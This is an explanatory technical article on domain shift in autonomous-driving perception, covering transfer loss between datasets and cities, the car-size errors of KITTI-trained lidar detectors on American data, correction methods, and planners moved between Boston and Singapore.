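# Driving perception models moved to new cities, climates and road conventions

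## What a driving model learns from one place, and how a loss after a move is measured

A self-driving car's perception model is a neural network that takes in data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points). From this data, it continuously estimates where other vehicles and pedestrians are, which way they face, where the lanes run and how far away everything is. Engineers train the network on recordings from particular places, often just a few cities, and its accuracy often falls when they use it elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much of this drop comes from the move itself.

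The most common output of a driving perception model is a box around each object. In the Waymo Open Dataset, a public set of recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, seven numbers describe each upright box: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) sets out this format and a simpler flat box for camera images. Other models label every pixel of an image as road, pavement, car and so on. Some draw the road layout, which *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) describes doing either as a grid seen from above with a class for each cell or as a set of lines for lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings. A model that has only cameras must infer distance, which lidar measures directly. An end-to-end driving model goes straight from sensor data to a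 planned path, so a perception failure inside it may show up only as a bad path.

Human annotators label the training data with the correct answers. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its output and these labels, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. The datasets take many hours to label but cover small areas. Waymo's has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, with about 12 million lidar boxes, all from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. The widely used nuScenes dataset covers about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore. KITTI, an older German dataset, was recorded around Karlsruhe in clear weather during the day.

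This procedure doesn't separate what is true of cars in general from what is true only of cars in Karlsruhe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* that a sensor reaches only the near side of a parked car, so the model has to fill in the rest from experience. That experience is limited to cars in the place where the model was trained.

Many of the conditions a driving model encounters can change with the place. Vehicles differ in size and type, streets differ in width and in how lanes join and split, and traffic keeps to the other side of the road in some countries. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adds the interactions that follow from these differences. For example, a driver who keeps left crosses oncoming traffic when turning right rather than left. Signs and signals differ in shape and language, and the animals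 by the road, the weather and the angle of the light also change. The sensors on the car often change too, which makes it much harder to measure the effects of the other differences.

### The scores

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover. If a car is 4 metres long and the predicted box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward, the boxes share 3 metres of length and together cover 5, so the IoU is 0.6. Sun and colleagues require an IoU of 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.5 for a pedestrian, so this prediction would count as both a missed car and a false alarm.

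Average precision (AP) turns many such verdicts into one score. A detector attaches a confidence to each box. If the tester lowers the confidence that a box needs in order to count, the detector finds more of the real objects (its recall rises) but usually raises more false alarms (its precision falls). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

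Here p(r) is the precision at recall r, and the maximum smooths out dips in the curve. A detector that finds half the cars with no false alarms, and never finds the other half at any setting, scores 50. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over object classes. Waymo also uses APH, a variant that gives less credit to an otherwise correct box that points the wrong way. All these scores depend on the matching rule, so AP values from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

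Planned paths need other measures. L2 error is the straight-line distance between the car's planned position and the human driver's recorded position at the same moment, usually averaged over several moments. It penalises any plan that differs from the human's, even one that may be good driving. The open-loop collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit a recorded object. "Open-loop" means that the recording stays the same whatever the plan was, so other drivers don't brake for the car and its mistakes don't carry over into the next second.

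*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, trained only on Boston recordings. Its L2 error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The comparison does not include a SparseDrive trained on Singapore recordings, so it is impossible to tell how much of the extra error a local model would also have made.

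### Home and away, or moved and local

The source is the place or dataset a model is trained on, and the target is the one it is moved to. Zero-shot transfer is using the model in the target without training it on any target data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data. Studies of moved models make one of two comparisons, and the choice affects how to interpret nearly every number in this field.

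An easy way to measure the loss after a move is to test the same model in the place where it was trained and in the new place. This requires labelled test data from the new place, but no training data. However, the two tests contain different scenes, so the score may drop partly because the new test is harder. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of models moved between real-world settings, gives the example of a model that counts wheat heads in photographs. The model may do worse in a new region simply because farmers there grow wheat more densely, which would also make counting harder for a model trained in that region. Densely parked scooters in a new city could lower a driving model's score in the same way.

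The fairer comparison evaluates two models on the target's test set, one trained in the source and one trained in the target. The transfer loss is the gap between their scores.

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. A detector scores 80 in its home city and 60 in a new one. A second detector, trained in the new city, scores 65 there. The drop from home is 20 points, but only 5 of them are transfer loss. The other 15 are the difficulty of the target, which the local model could not escape either. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, who work on language models and not on driving, give the general rule:

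home − away = (local − away) + (home − local)

80 − 60 = (65 − 60) + (80 − 65)

The last term is negative when the target is the easier place. The drop in score from home then understates the transfer loss, and the score may even rise.

Sun and colleagues trained one lidar detector on San Francisco scenes and another on suburban scenes from Phoenix and Mountain View, then tested each in both settings. All the scenes came from the same Waymo sensor suite. The scores below are APH at the harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels, and the last three columns are differences between those scores.

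| Object and move | Home | Away | Local model | Drop from home | Transfer loss | Difficulty of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80 | 60 | 65 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Vehicles, city to suburbs | 49.2 | 36.7 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Vehicles, suburbs to city | 44.0 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 1.5 | 6.7 | −5.2 |
| Pedestrians, city to suburbs | 47.6 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 27.0 |
| Pedestrians, suburbs to city | 20.6 | 29.7 | 47.6 | −9.1 | 17.9 | −27.0 |

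The suburban vehicle detector scored only 1.5 points lower in San Francisco than at home, but it trailed the local detector by 6.7 points, nearly as much as the city detector lost when moved to the suburbs. (Sun and colleagues put these two losses slightly higher in their text than in their table, at 8.0 and 7.6.) The suburban pedestrian detector scored 9.1 points higher in San Francisco than at home, yet was still 17.9 points behind a local one. These scores are now dated. *STELLAR* (2026) reports an overall score of 75.7 on the Waymo data for a model with large-scale pre-training, though that figure pools object classes and so isn't directly comparable.

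The pedestrian results also show a weakness in the fairer comparison. The suburban training set had about 210,000 labelled pedestrian boxes, against 2 million in San Francisco. A detector trained on both sets scored 25.7 in the suburbs, five points above the detector trained only on suburban data. So the local detector had too few examples, and some of the 27 points attributed to difficulty are due to that shortage.

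A proper reference would need as much labelled data from the target as from the source, which hardly anyone has. *WILDS* considers a purely local model infeasible for all its datasets and, where possible, uses one trained on a mixture of source and target data instead. *CityGen* (2026), which moves models from Singapore to Boston, similarly trains its reference on both cities and calls it an approximate upper bound. *RoCA* (2025) fine-tunes the moved planner on the target city and compares its performance before and after. These substitutes can set the reference too high or too low. A mixed model may do worse than a local one because it has to fit two places, or better because it has more data, as in Waymo's suburbs.

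The home score can mislead too, because it is inflated when the test recordings come from streets that also appear in the training data, as most of those in nuScenes do.

### A new dataset usually brings new sensors

Most public driving datasets each come from a single organisation's cars, fitted with the instruments it chose. Among the five that Wang and colleagues compared, KITTI's car had one lidar with 64 beams, nuScenes's had one with 32, and Waymo's had five lidars. An average car in Waymo's data has about ten times as many lidar points on it as one in nuScenes's. The labelling rules also differ, including the number of object types. A researcher who trains on one dataset and tests on another therefore changes the country, the instruments and often the definition of the task at once.

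This can make a detector score higher after a move. In the same study, a detector trained on nuScenes scored 40.7 AP on nuScenes and 68.2 on Waymo's recordings, a gain of 27.5 points, for cars in bird's-eye view at moderate difficulty. Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training, which seems right because denser point clouds make an easier test. A detector trained on Waymo data scored 85.9 on the Waymo recordings, so the transfer loss was 17.7 points. This comparison is fairer because both detectors take the same test, but the loss still can't be attributed to location alone, since the nuScenes detector was trained with a different lidar. The same confound affects the best-known drop in this literature, that of a KITTI-trained detector on Waymo recordings.

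Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, come close to isolating the effect of a change in sensors. They recorded in one region of Japan with two vehicles, a robotaxi with its main lidar on the roof and a self-driving bus with lidars at the front, rear and front corners, and used the same labelling rules for both. On the bus's recordings, the taxi-trained detector scored 53.1 mAP and the bus-trained one 62.0, a transfer loss of 8.9 points within a single region. Much of the loss came from one class, other buses, on which the taxi-trained detector scored only 36.4. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the bus's training data raised the overall score to 61.8, recovering nearly all of the loss. Some of the 8.9 points may come from differences in the scenes, because the two vehicles did not record the same ones.

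A change of camera can also cause errors in estimated distance. In a simple camera model, the height of a car in the image is proportional to focal length divided by distance. If the new lens has a focal length a quarter longer, a car at 50 metres looks as large as one at 40 metres did in training, and a model that has learned to read distance from size will place it 10 metres too near. *Test-time Correction* (2024) shows such a mismatch between nuScenes and Waymo images and identifies it as the cause of the severe losses of camera-only detectors moved between the two.

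Simulation lets researchers change the cameras while keeping everything else the same. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, found a marked loss of accuracy when they moved detectors between camera setups. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, rendered identical simulated drives through 14 camera arrangements. Three of their four detectors failed almost completely when the cameras' field of view changed. Training on a mixture of six arrangements did not solve the problem. On three unseen arrangements, one detector still scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower than versions trained on those arrangements. These results suggest that camera mounting matters, but I would not apply the percentages to real cars, because the detectors were weak to begin with (the best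 averaged 0.163 mAP on a scale of 0 to 1) and the streets were synthetic.

The cleaner geographic evidence comes from comparing places within a single dataset that used one sensor setup, such as San Francisco and its suburban counterparts in Waymo, or Boston and Singapore in nuScenes.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, roads, weather and times in which an automated driving system is meant to operate. One system's ODD might be the surface streets of a single city, day and night, but not in snow. The developer chooses the ODD, and it need not match the training data. A company can include a district where it collected no training data, or exclude rain even though the data contains many rainy drives.

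Separating transfer loss from difficulty helps an operator decide how to extend the operational design domain (ODD) to a new city. The detector in the invented example scores 60 there, and the car has to drive with that performance whatever the cause. Training on local recordings might recover about 5 points, perhaps a few more if the engineers add the recordings to the old data instead of training on them alone. The other 15 points are due to the city's difficulty, so the operator needs a better model or better sensors, or has to leave the hardest streets and weather outside the ODD.

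## From Germany to the United States: detectors that learned the wrong car size

The best-known drop in accuracy in this field occurs when lidar detectors trained on KITTI, a dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, are tested on American recordings. Wang and colleagues measured the drop in 2020 and traced most of it to the size of the cars. The best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time was the Ford F-Series, a pickup truck about 5.3 metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 metres. Detectors trained on German cars drew boxes that were too small for American ones.

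Wang and colleagues trained two lidar-only detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, separately on each of five datasets and tested every trained version on all five. Besides KITTI and Waymo, the datasets were Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh), Lyft (Palo Alto) and nuScenes. PointRCNN works directly on the lidar points, proposing places where a car might be and then fitting a box to each. PIXOR sorts the points into a grid of small cells and outputs boxes as seen from above. The researchers converted all the data to KITTI's format, kept only objects in the front camera's view, and counted a car as detected if the predicted box reached an IoU of 0.7. Easy cases are unobstructed cars within 30 metres, while moderate cases extend to 70 metres and include partly hidden cars.

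On Waymo's easy cases, PointRCNN scored 11.9 AP in 3D when trained on KITTI and 85.3 when trained on Waymo, a gap of 73.4 points. (The paper's text calls these figures moderate, but its table lists them as easy and gives 12.3 and 67.9 for moderate.) When boxes were compared from above, ignoring height, the scores were 45.2 and 90.1. In the opposite direction, a Waymo-trained PointRCNN scored 13.1 in 3D on KITTI, compared with 82.5 for the KITTI-trained one. PIXOR scored 28.3 from above on Waymo when trained on KITTI and 87.2 when trained on Waymo.

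The KITTI detectors were trained on only 3,712 scenes, against 12,000 for the Waymo detectors, so the comparison isn't quite even. But the KITTI-trained PointRCNN scored 82.5 on KITTI's own easy cases, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain much of a 73-point gap.

### Good detection, bad boxes

A score of 11.9 could mean that the detector misses nearly every car, or that it finds the cars but draws boxes that don't fit. To find out which, Wang and colleagues tested detectors trained on other datasets on KITTI and lowered the IoU threshold. The scores rose immediately, and below a threshold of about 0.4 these detectors did about as well as KITTI's own, so they were finding the cars but fitting the boxes poorly.

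A predicted box can have the wrong centre, heading or size. Wang and colleagues next tested the effect of size alone. For every predicted box that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2, they substituted the car's true dimensions and kept the predicted position and heading. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1.

True car sizes also help a local detector, so the fairest comparison gives them to both detectors. The study's supplementary tables contain the numbers for this comparison. All scores below are PointRCNN's 3D AP on easy cases, and the two loss columns show differences between those scores.

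| KITTI-trained detector moved to | Moved | Local | Transfer loss | Moved, true sizes | Local, true sizes | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 11.9 | 85.3 | 73.4 | 77.1 | 86.2 | 9.1 |
| Lyft | 51.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 | 74.8 | 87.3 | 12.5 |
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 57.8 | 30.1 | 65.7 | 77.3 | 11.6 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 38.1 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 46.4 | 12.9 |

Wrong car sizes account for nearly nine-tenths of the loss on Waymo, a little over 60% on Lyft and Argoverse, and about half on nuScenes. The remaining loss is similar on all four datasets, between 9 and 13 points. When detections are scored from above, the loss on Waymo disappears once sizes are corrected (90.3 for the moved detector and 90.2 for the local one).

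When Wang and colleagues ran the Waymo-trained detector on KITTI, it predicted boxes roughly the size of Waymo's cars, although KITTI's cars are smaller.

### Why a small error in size counts as a miss

Wang and colleagues also collected four years of car sales figures. The average car sold in Germany was 1.49 metres high, 1.79 wide and 4.40 long, and the average in the United States was 1.75 by 1.93 by 5.15. Suppose a detector places a German-sized box perfectly on the average American car. The box lies entirely inside the car, so the overlap is the volume of the box, and the space that the two cover together is the volume of the car:

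3D IoU = (1.49 × 1.79 × 4.40) / (1.75 × 1.93 × 5.15) = 11.7 / 17.4 ≈ 0.67

IoU from above = (1.79 × 4.40) / (1.93 × 5.15) = 7.88 / 9.94 ≈ 0.79

No side of the box is more than 15% too short, but the errors in length, width and height compound, so the 3D overlap falls just under the threshold of 0.7. The box therefore counts as a miss in 3D, but as a hit when scored from above, because that view ignores height.

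The boxes in the datasets differ in size by more than the sales figures do. KITTI's average car is 1.53 by 1.62 by 3.89 metres and Waymo's is 1.79 by 2.11 by 4.80. For these sizes, the same calculation gives an IoU of 0.53 in 3D and 0.62 from above. Both are too low to count as a correct detection, which fits the low score of 45.2 from above.

The discrepancy is clearest in width. American cars are 14 centimetres wider than German ones in the sales data, but Waymo's boxes are 49 centimetres wider than KITTI's. KITTI was recorded in Karlsruhe in 2011, when the cars on the road were different from those sold several years later. Waymo also puts all vehicles, including trucks, in one class. Some of the apparent difference between German and American cars therefore probably comes from differences in labelling. Labelling also varies among the American datasets, since Argoverse labels the F-Series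 as a car, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks.

### Three corrections

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to correct the size error, each of which needs some information from the target.

Output transformation, the crudest method, adds the difference between the two places' average car dimensions to every box that the detector predicts, with no further training. It over-corrects because the detector already predicts somewhat larger boxes for large cars, based on the points on them, rather than always repeating the average size from its training data. If a German-trained detector draws a 4.90-metre box around a 5.15-metre car, adding the full 0.75-metre difference in average length makes the box 5.65 metres long. The box goes from 25 centimetres too short to 50 centimetres too long.

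Statistical normalization changes the training data instead. It resizes every labelled car in the source recordings by the difference in average car size between source and target, scales the lidar points inside its bounding box to match, and puts them back in the scene. Engineers then fine-tune the detector on these altered scenes. They need the target region's average car size, but no recordings from there.

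Few-shot fine-tuning needs a handful of labelled target scenes, ten in the main experiment. The scores are again for PointRCNN on easy cases.

| Detector | KITTI to Waymo, 3D | KITTI to Waymo, from above | Waymo to KITTI, 3D | Waymo to KITTI, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, unchanged | 11.9 | 45.2 | 13.1 | 51.9 |
| Output transformation | 16.2 | 86.1 | 3.9 | 64.0 |
| Statistical normalization | 53.3 | 84.6 | 48.7 | 82.1 |
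| Fine-tuned on 10 scenes | 70.9 | 87.4 | 67.0 | 81.0 |
| Local | 85.3 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 88.0 |

Output transformation looks useless on Waymo when boxes are scored in 3D but excellent when they are scored from above. A box that fits from above but fails in 3D must have the wrong height or vertical position, so most of the remaining error in this transfer is vertical. In the other direction, from the United States to Germany, the same correction made the 3D score worse than no correction.

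The gain from fine-tuning is large for only ten labelled scenes. In another test, detectors trained on Lyft and Waymo data and then fine-tuned on 20 labelled KITTI scenes did about as well as a detector trained from scratch on 500. Fine-tuning also exposes the detector to the target dataset's lidar, streets and labelling conventions, so car size doesn't fully explain its lead over normalization.

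Normalization worked less well with sales figures than with averages taken from the datasets. On Waymo it reached only 22.8 with sales figures, against 53.3 with the dataset average, so an engineer who took the average from a vehicle registry would have recovered a quarter as much accuracy. On Lyft the scores were close, at 69.9 and 73.3. These results are more evidence that the gap between KITTI and Waymo reflects more than the cars people buy.

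If car size is the cause, normalization should have little effect between places with similar cars. Its gains were smaller between the American datasets, and some scores fell. The Lyft-trained detector rose from 64.7 to 66.4 on Waymo, and the Argoverse-trained one dropped from 21.8 to 18.6 on nuScenes.

### How much of the loss comes from the lidar

The sensor differences between the datasets are easy to detect. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the dataset from the lidar points on a single car, and it was almost always right. A second classifier, given only the dimensions of the car's bounding box, reliably distinguished KITTI from the other four datasets but was worse at telling those four apart.

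Differences between the lidars can't explain most of the loss on Waymo. Normalization recovered 41.4 of the 73.4 points lost, even though it only resizes the cars in the KITTI data and doesn't correct for the different lidar. The remaining 32 points could come from the lidar, the labels, or size differences that a single average doesn't capture.

The effect of the lidar also depends on the detector. PointRCNN resamples every scene to the same number of points, which hides some of the difference in point density. PIXOR doesn't resample, and when trained on Waymo it scored 9.8 in bird's-eye view on KITTI's easy cases. Adding PointRCNN's resampling raised that score to 28.6, but lowered the KITTI-trained PIXOR's score on Waymo from 28.3 to 13.4.

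*Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) included a move from Waymo to nuScenes. Waymo's average car is less than 8% larger than nuScenes's in every dimension, but nuScenes's lidar is much sparser. PV-RCNN, a newer lidar detector, scored 21.2 in 3D on nuScenes's moderate cases after training on Waymo and 37.3 after training on nuScenes, a transfer loss of about 16 points. The loss was about 52 points on KITTI, where cars are much smaller.

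They then scored each dimension of the boxes separately, with a stricter overlap of 0.85. On KITTI's easy cases, the Waymo-trained PV-RCNN scored 89.0 for height, 73.9 for length and only 12.1 for width. The two datasets' average car sizes also differ most in width, by 30%, compared with 23% for length and 17% for height. On nuScenes, width instead scored highest of the three, at 32.2, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors there to sparse points. These results are consistent with car size being the main problem in moves to and from KITTI, and point density mattering more between Waymo and nuScenes.

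The division is only approximate, because the streets changed too. Isolating the sensor's effect exactly would require a dataset in which two types of vehicle recorded the same scenes at the same time. Embacher and colleagues found no such dataset, real or synthetic, so they turned to simulation.

### What the error means for a car in traffic

A box sized for a German car counts as a miss on an American car at an IoU threshold of 0.7, but a planner would still receive a box in roughly the right place. The danger depends on which end of the box is wrong, which IoU does not measure.

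A self-driving car following an American car needs to know where that car's rear bumper is, and its lidar sees the bumper well. Suppose the detector's box is too short by 0.75 metres, the difference in average length. If the rear of the box is in the right place, the whole error lies at the hidden front and the following distance is correct. If the centre is right instead, the rear of the box lies 0.375 metres ahead of the real bumper, and the self-driving car overestimates the gap by that much. This hardly matters at a motorway distance but could matter in a queue of nearly stationary cars.

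Suppose a merging car approaches a pickup from behind and to the side, and its planner chooses the space in front of the pickup. The car can't see the pickup's front end, so it relies on the detector's estimate of the pickup's length. If a German-trained detector places the rear correctly but makes the box 0.75 metres too short, the space appears longer by the same amount. An American-trained detector in Germany would instead draw boxes that are too long, making gaps appear too short. That error is more likely to cause hesitation or unnecessary braking than a collision.

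The threshold can also be too lenient. If the German-sized box from the worked example slides 0.6 metres forward, its IoU from above is still 0.72, so it counts as a hit even though its rear edge is almost a metre ahead of the real rear bumper. The perfectly centred box that counted as a miss in 3D is much safer for a following car.

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, tested how well IoU reflects the risk of collision. They ran PV-RCNN on Waymo's validation data and enlarged the outline of the recording car by 80%, so that near misses counted as collisions. Then they compared the collisions implied by the detector's boxes with those implied by the objects' real outlines. The boxes' mean IoU was nearly the same when the two agreed on a collision (0.903) as when only one of them implied a collision (0.904), so it did not distinguish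 the detector's correct collision predictions from its errors.

One proposed measure takes the error in the distance to the object's boundary, both along the car's direction of travel and across it, and uses the larger of the two. This error averaged 11 centimetres in the correct cases and 16 in the wrong ones. A box with a high IoU can still protrude into the car's path and make the car brake suddenly, which risks a rear-end collision. The detector in this test was trained and tested on Waymo data, so the result concerns the choice of score, not the effect of moving a detector to a new place.

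Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen*, apply a similar idea to moved detectors. They argue that the two sides of a car nearest the sensor matter most for avoiding a collision. Their measure adds three distances: from the nearest corner of the predicted box to the nearest corner of the true one, and from each of the two adjacent corners to the corresponding true edge. If this sum is G metres, the score that replaces IoU is

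1 / (1 + G)

To pass a threshold of 0.7, the three errors together must be less than about 43 centimetres.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2025) report in *CornerPoint3D* that a moved detector can get the near sides of a car wrong as well as the far sides. They moved SECOND and CenterPoint, two widely used lidar detectors, from Waymo to KITTI and scored them both ways. These are the AP values for moderate cases.

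| Detector on KITTI | Whole box, 3D | Near sides |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND, trained on Waymo | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| SECOND, with statistical normalization | 55.5 | 20.5 |
| SECOND, trained on KITTI | 72.1 | 53.3 |
| CenterPoint, trained on Waymo | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| CenterPoint, with statistical normalization | 56.7 | 24.9 |
| CenterPoint, trained on KITTI | 73.6 | 56.8 |

Normalization recovered almost three-quarters of the loss for the whole box, but only 23% of the loss for the near sides with SECOND and 33% with CenterPoint. Correcting the average size makes the boxes overlap the cars much better, but it doesn't put the nearest surface in the right place. Zhang and colleagues improved on this by adding a stage that adjusts only the nearest corner and the heading, which raised the near-side scores to 34.2 for SECOND and 30.1 for CenterPoint. These scores show that a corrected 3D score is weak evidence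 of accurate distances, although they don't show that the cars would crash, because a total of 43 centimetres over three distances is a demanding standard.

### Later work on moving lidar detectors

After 2020, much of the research turned to self-training, which uses unlabelled recordings from the target. The moved detector labels these recordings, and engineers train it further on the boxes it is most confident about, called pseudo-labels. *Exploiting Playbacks in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection* (2021) describes a basic version that keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.8. *ST3D* (2021) first applies random object scaling, which enlarges or shrinks the cars in the source data so that the detector relies less on one typical size. *ST3D++* (2021), an extended version, used KITTI's average object sizes to adapt detectors from Waymo to KITTI, and these outperformed detectors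 trained on KITTI itself.

An independent test of the original method was less encouraging. Zhang, Lee and colleagues applied ST3D to PV-RCNN on the same move. The unchanged detector scored 18.9 in 3D on moderate cases, and random object scaling alone raised this to 35.6 without any target recordings. Self-training then gave scores from 38.2 to 50.2, depending on when they stopped training. A detector trained on KITTI scored 70.5. Choosing the best stopping point requires labels from the target, which the method is supposed to do without. The adapted detector also became worse on Waymo, so a company that used it in a new country would have to keep the old model for the original country. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition on robot perception, describes this family of methods as effective in limited settings.

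Newer architectures haven't removed the loss. In the same 2024 tests, a detector built on transformers, the network design behind large language models, scored 26.9 on KITTI when trained on Waymo and 59.6 when trained on KITTI. Adding camera images worsened results on a move from nuScenes to KITTI, perhaps because the two datasets' images differ so much in size and content.

Some of the largest recent gains came from changing how a detector represents points. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025) argue in *GBlobs* that standard detectors, which use absolute coordinates, depend too much on where objects usually are. Their method instead describes the local shape of each small group of points. Among methods that use no target data, it beat the best earlier results by 21 mAP from Waymo to KITTI and by 13 from KITTI to Waymo. It gained this much without any information about car sizes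 in the target region, so size is probably not the only thing detectors overlearn.

Tanaka and colleagues report that detectors trained on a combination of KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo and the Chinese dataset ONCE did worse than detectors trained on each one separately, even though the combination covers more car sizes and sensors. *UniFlow* (2025) suggests conflicting labels as a possible reason. The F-Series, labelled a car in one dataset and sometimes a truck in another, is an example of such a conflict. *UniFlow* successfully combines datasets for scene flow, the task of estimating how each lidar point moves, where the name of the object doesn't matter. Its model outperformed earlier models built for a dataset of autonomous truck recordings by 30.1%, without having trained on that dataset.

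Large pre-trained models have made more progress with cameras than with lidar. *WildDet3D* (2026) is a detector that finds objects specified by a text prompt or a box. It was trained on six indoor and outdoor datasets, including KITTI and nuScenes. On Argoverse 2, it scored 43.4 AP, against 14.8 for an earlier detector. Neither model had trained on Argoverse 2, so the gain shows better zero-shot transfer but not how much transfer loss remains. It also doesn't test the car-size explanation, since the training data already included American streets. For lidar, *AutoExpert* (2025) found that a CenterPoint trained on Argoverse 2 did poorly on nuScenes, attributed this to the different sensors, and called for large pre-trained lidar models. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) still treats each lidar's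 pattern of points as an obstacle between datasets, in the related task of labelling every point.

The car-size explanation still holds between Waymo and KITTI, the datasets for which it became known. Detectors tested in 2025 failed between them much as PointRCNN had, and the same correction recovered most of their 3D score. The explanation does not hold for every pair of datasets. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that normalization raised scores from Waymo to nuScenes only from 16.1 to 16.4 for SECOND and from 16.7 to 18.0 for CenterPoint, while the same detectors trained on nuScenes scored 22.6 and 30.7.

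The move from nuScenes to KITTI is harder to explain. The average car is about a fifth larger in nuScenes than in KITTI, so normalization should work, but it raised SECOND only from 11.8 to 14.3 and CenterPoint from 8.3 to 18.1. Detectors trained on KITTI itself score above 70. PointRCNN gained more on this move in the 2020 study, from 10.7 to 31.0, and substituting the true sizes raised it to 47.3. So the boxes were the wrong size, but training on cars of the right average size was not enough to correct them. A detector trained on sparse lidar may have learned to estimate size poorly from points, and changing the average size of the training cars would not fix that.

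A company that takes its own cars abroad keeps the same lidar, so it should avoid much of the accuracy loss that comes from changing sensors, but it should still face the difference in car size. It can easily check for this before launch, because a few labelled local scenes are enough to show whether the detector's boxes are consistently too short or too long.

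## Boston and Singapore: new streets and the other side of the road

Boston and Singapore are the usual pair for testing how well a driving model transfers to a new city, because two large public datasets cover both. Models trained in one city do worse in the other, and perception seems to degrade more than planning. In a benchmark that tests both tasks, a camera detector trained in Singapore scored 38% lower in Boston than one trained on both cities, while the position error of a planner's paths was 20% higher. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, so the move changes the driving side along with the streets, buildings and traffic, and few results separate these causes.

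### Two datasets that cover both cities

nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each from Boston's Seaport and three districts of Singapore: One-North, Queenstown and Holland Village. Both cities share one sensor setup and one set of labelling rules, so a move between them avoids the changes that complicate moves between KITTI and Waymo. Of the 28,130 labelled frames in the training set, *CityGen* counts 12,435 from Singapore, which leaves 15,695 for Boston. A Boston-trained model thus has about a quarter more data to learn from than a Singapore-trained one.

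The official nuScenes split has scenes from both Boston and Singapore in its training and test sets, so it doesn't measure how well a model handles a move from one city to the other. To test that, researchers have to split the scenes by city themselves. Unlike the official split, this also guarantees that the test streets are new to the model.

nuPlan, a later and larger dataset from the makers of nuScenes, covers Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Its main purpose is planning. In the nuPlan studies below, the planner receives a map and the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so it can't overlook a car or misjudge a distance. These results show how driving behaviour transfers and tell us nothing about perception. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenarios come from One-North, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* notes, so "Singapore" in a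 nuPlan result means a single district.

### What Singapore-trained perception loses in Boston

In its benchmark, *CityGen* trains three camera-based models on Singapore scenes and tests them on Boston scenes. StreamPETR detects objects in 3D. Cross-View Transformer segments the ground around the car by dividing it into a grid and labeling each cell. UniAD is an end-to-end model that the benchmark scores on its planned paths. The reference versions of all three were trained on the full nuScenes dataset.

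| Test in Boston | Trained in Singapore | Trained on both cities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, mAP | 10.18 | 16.45 | 6.27 |
| Segmentation, IoU in % | 43.47 | 76.01 | 32.54 |
| Planning, L2 error in metres | 1.045 | 0.871 | 0.174 |
| Planning, collision rate in % | 0.442 | 0.373 | 0.069 |

The gap probably overestimates the transfer loss, because the reference models had more than twice as much training data as the moved ones. *CityGen* also doesn't specify whether the reference models were trained on the Boston test scenes. If they were, their scores are inflated, most of all for segmentation, since a model can memorise the layout of a street. Both detection scores are low in absolute terms.

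Still, the perception losses are proportionally much larger than the planning loss, partly because a planner can score well on nuScenes with little information about its surroundings. *RoCA* lists results for AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own recent motion and no camera or lidar data. On the official test set, its L2 error was 0.66 metres, practically the same as the 0.65 metres of SparseDrive, which uses six cameras. Most recorded driving is simple, and a car that has been going straight at a steady speed usually continues to do so. When the car had to turn, AD-MLP's error rose to 1.13 metres and its collision rate to 1.40%, against 0.85 metres and 0.31% for SparseDrive. The average score of a planner moved to a new city can therefore look tolerable even when its perception has become much worse.

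### Planners moved in both directions

*RoCA* moves SparseDrive and VAD, another camera-based end-to-end planner, from Boston to Singapore and from Singapore to Boston. It also fine-tunes each moved planner on paths driven by humans in the target city, which gives a rough idea of what a local planner could achieve. These are the L2 errors in metres.

| Planner and move | Moved, unchanged | Fine-tuned on target | Gap |
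|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | 0.904 | 0.544 | 0.360 |
| SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston | 1.014 | 0.671 | 0.343 |
| VAD, Boston to Singapore | 1.245 | 1.193 | 0.052 |
| VAD, Singapore to Boston | 1.157 | 1.105 | 0.052 |

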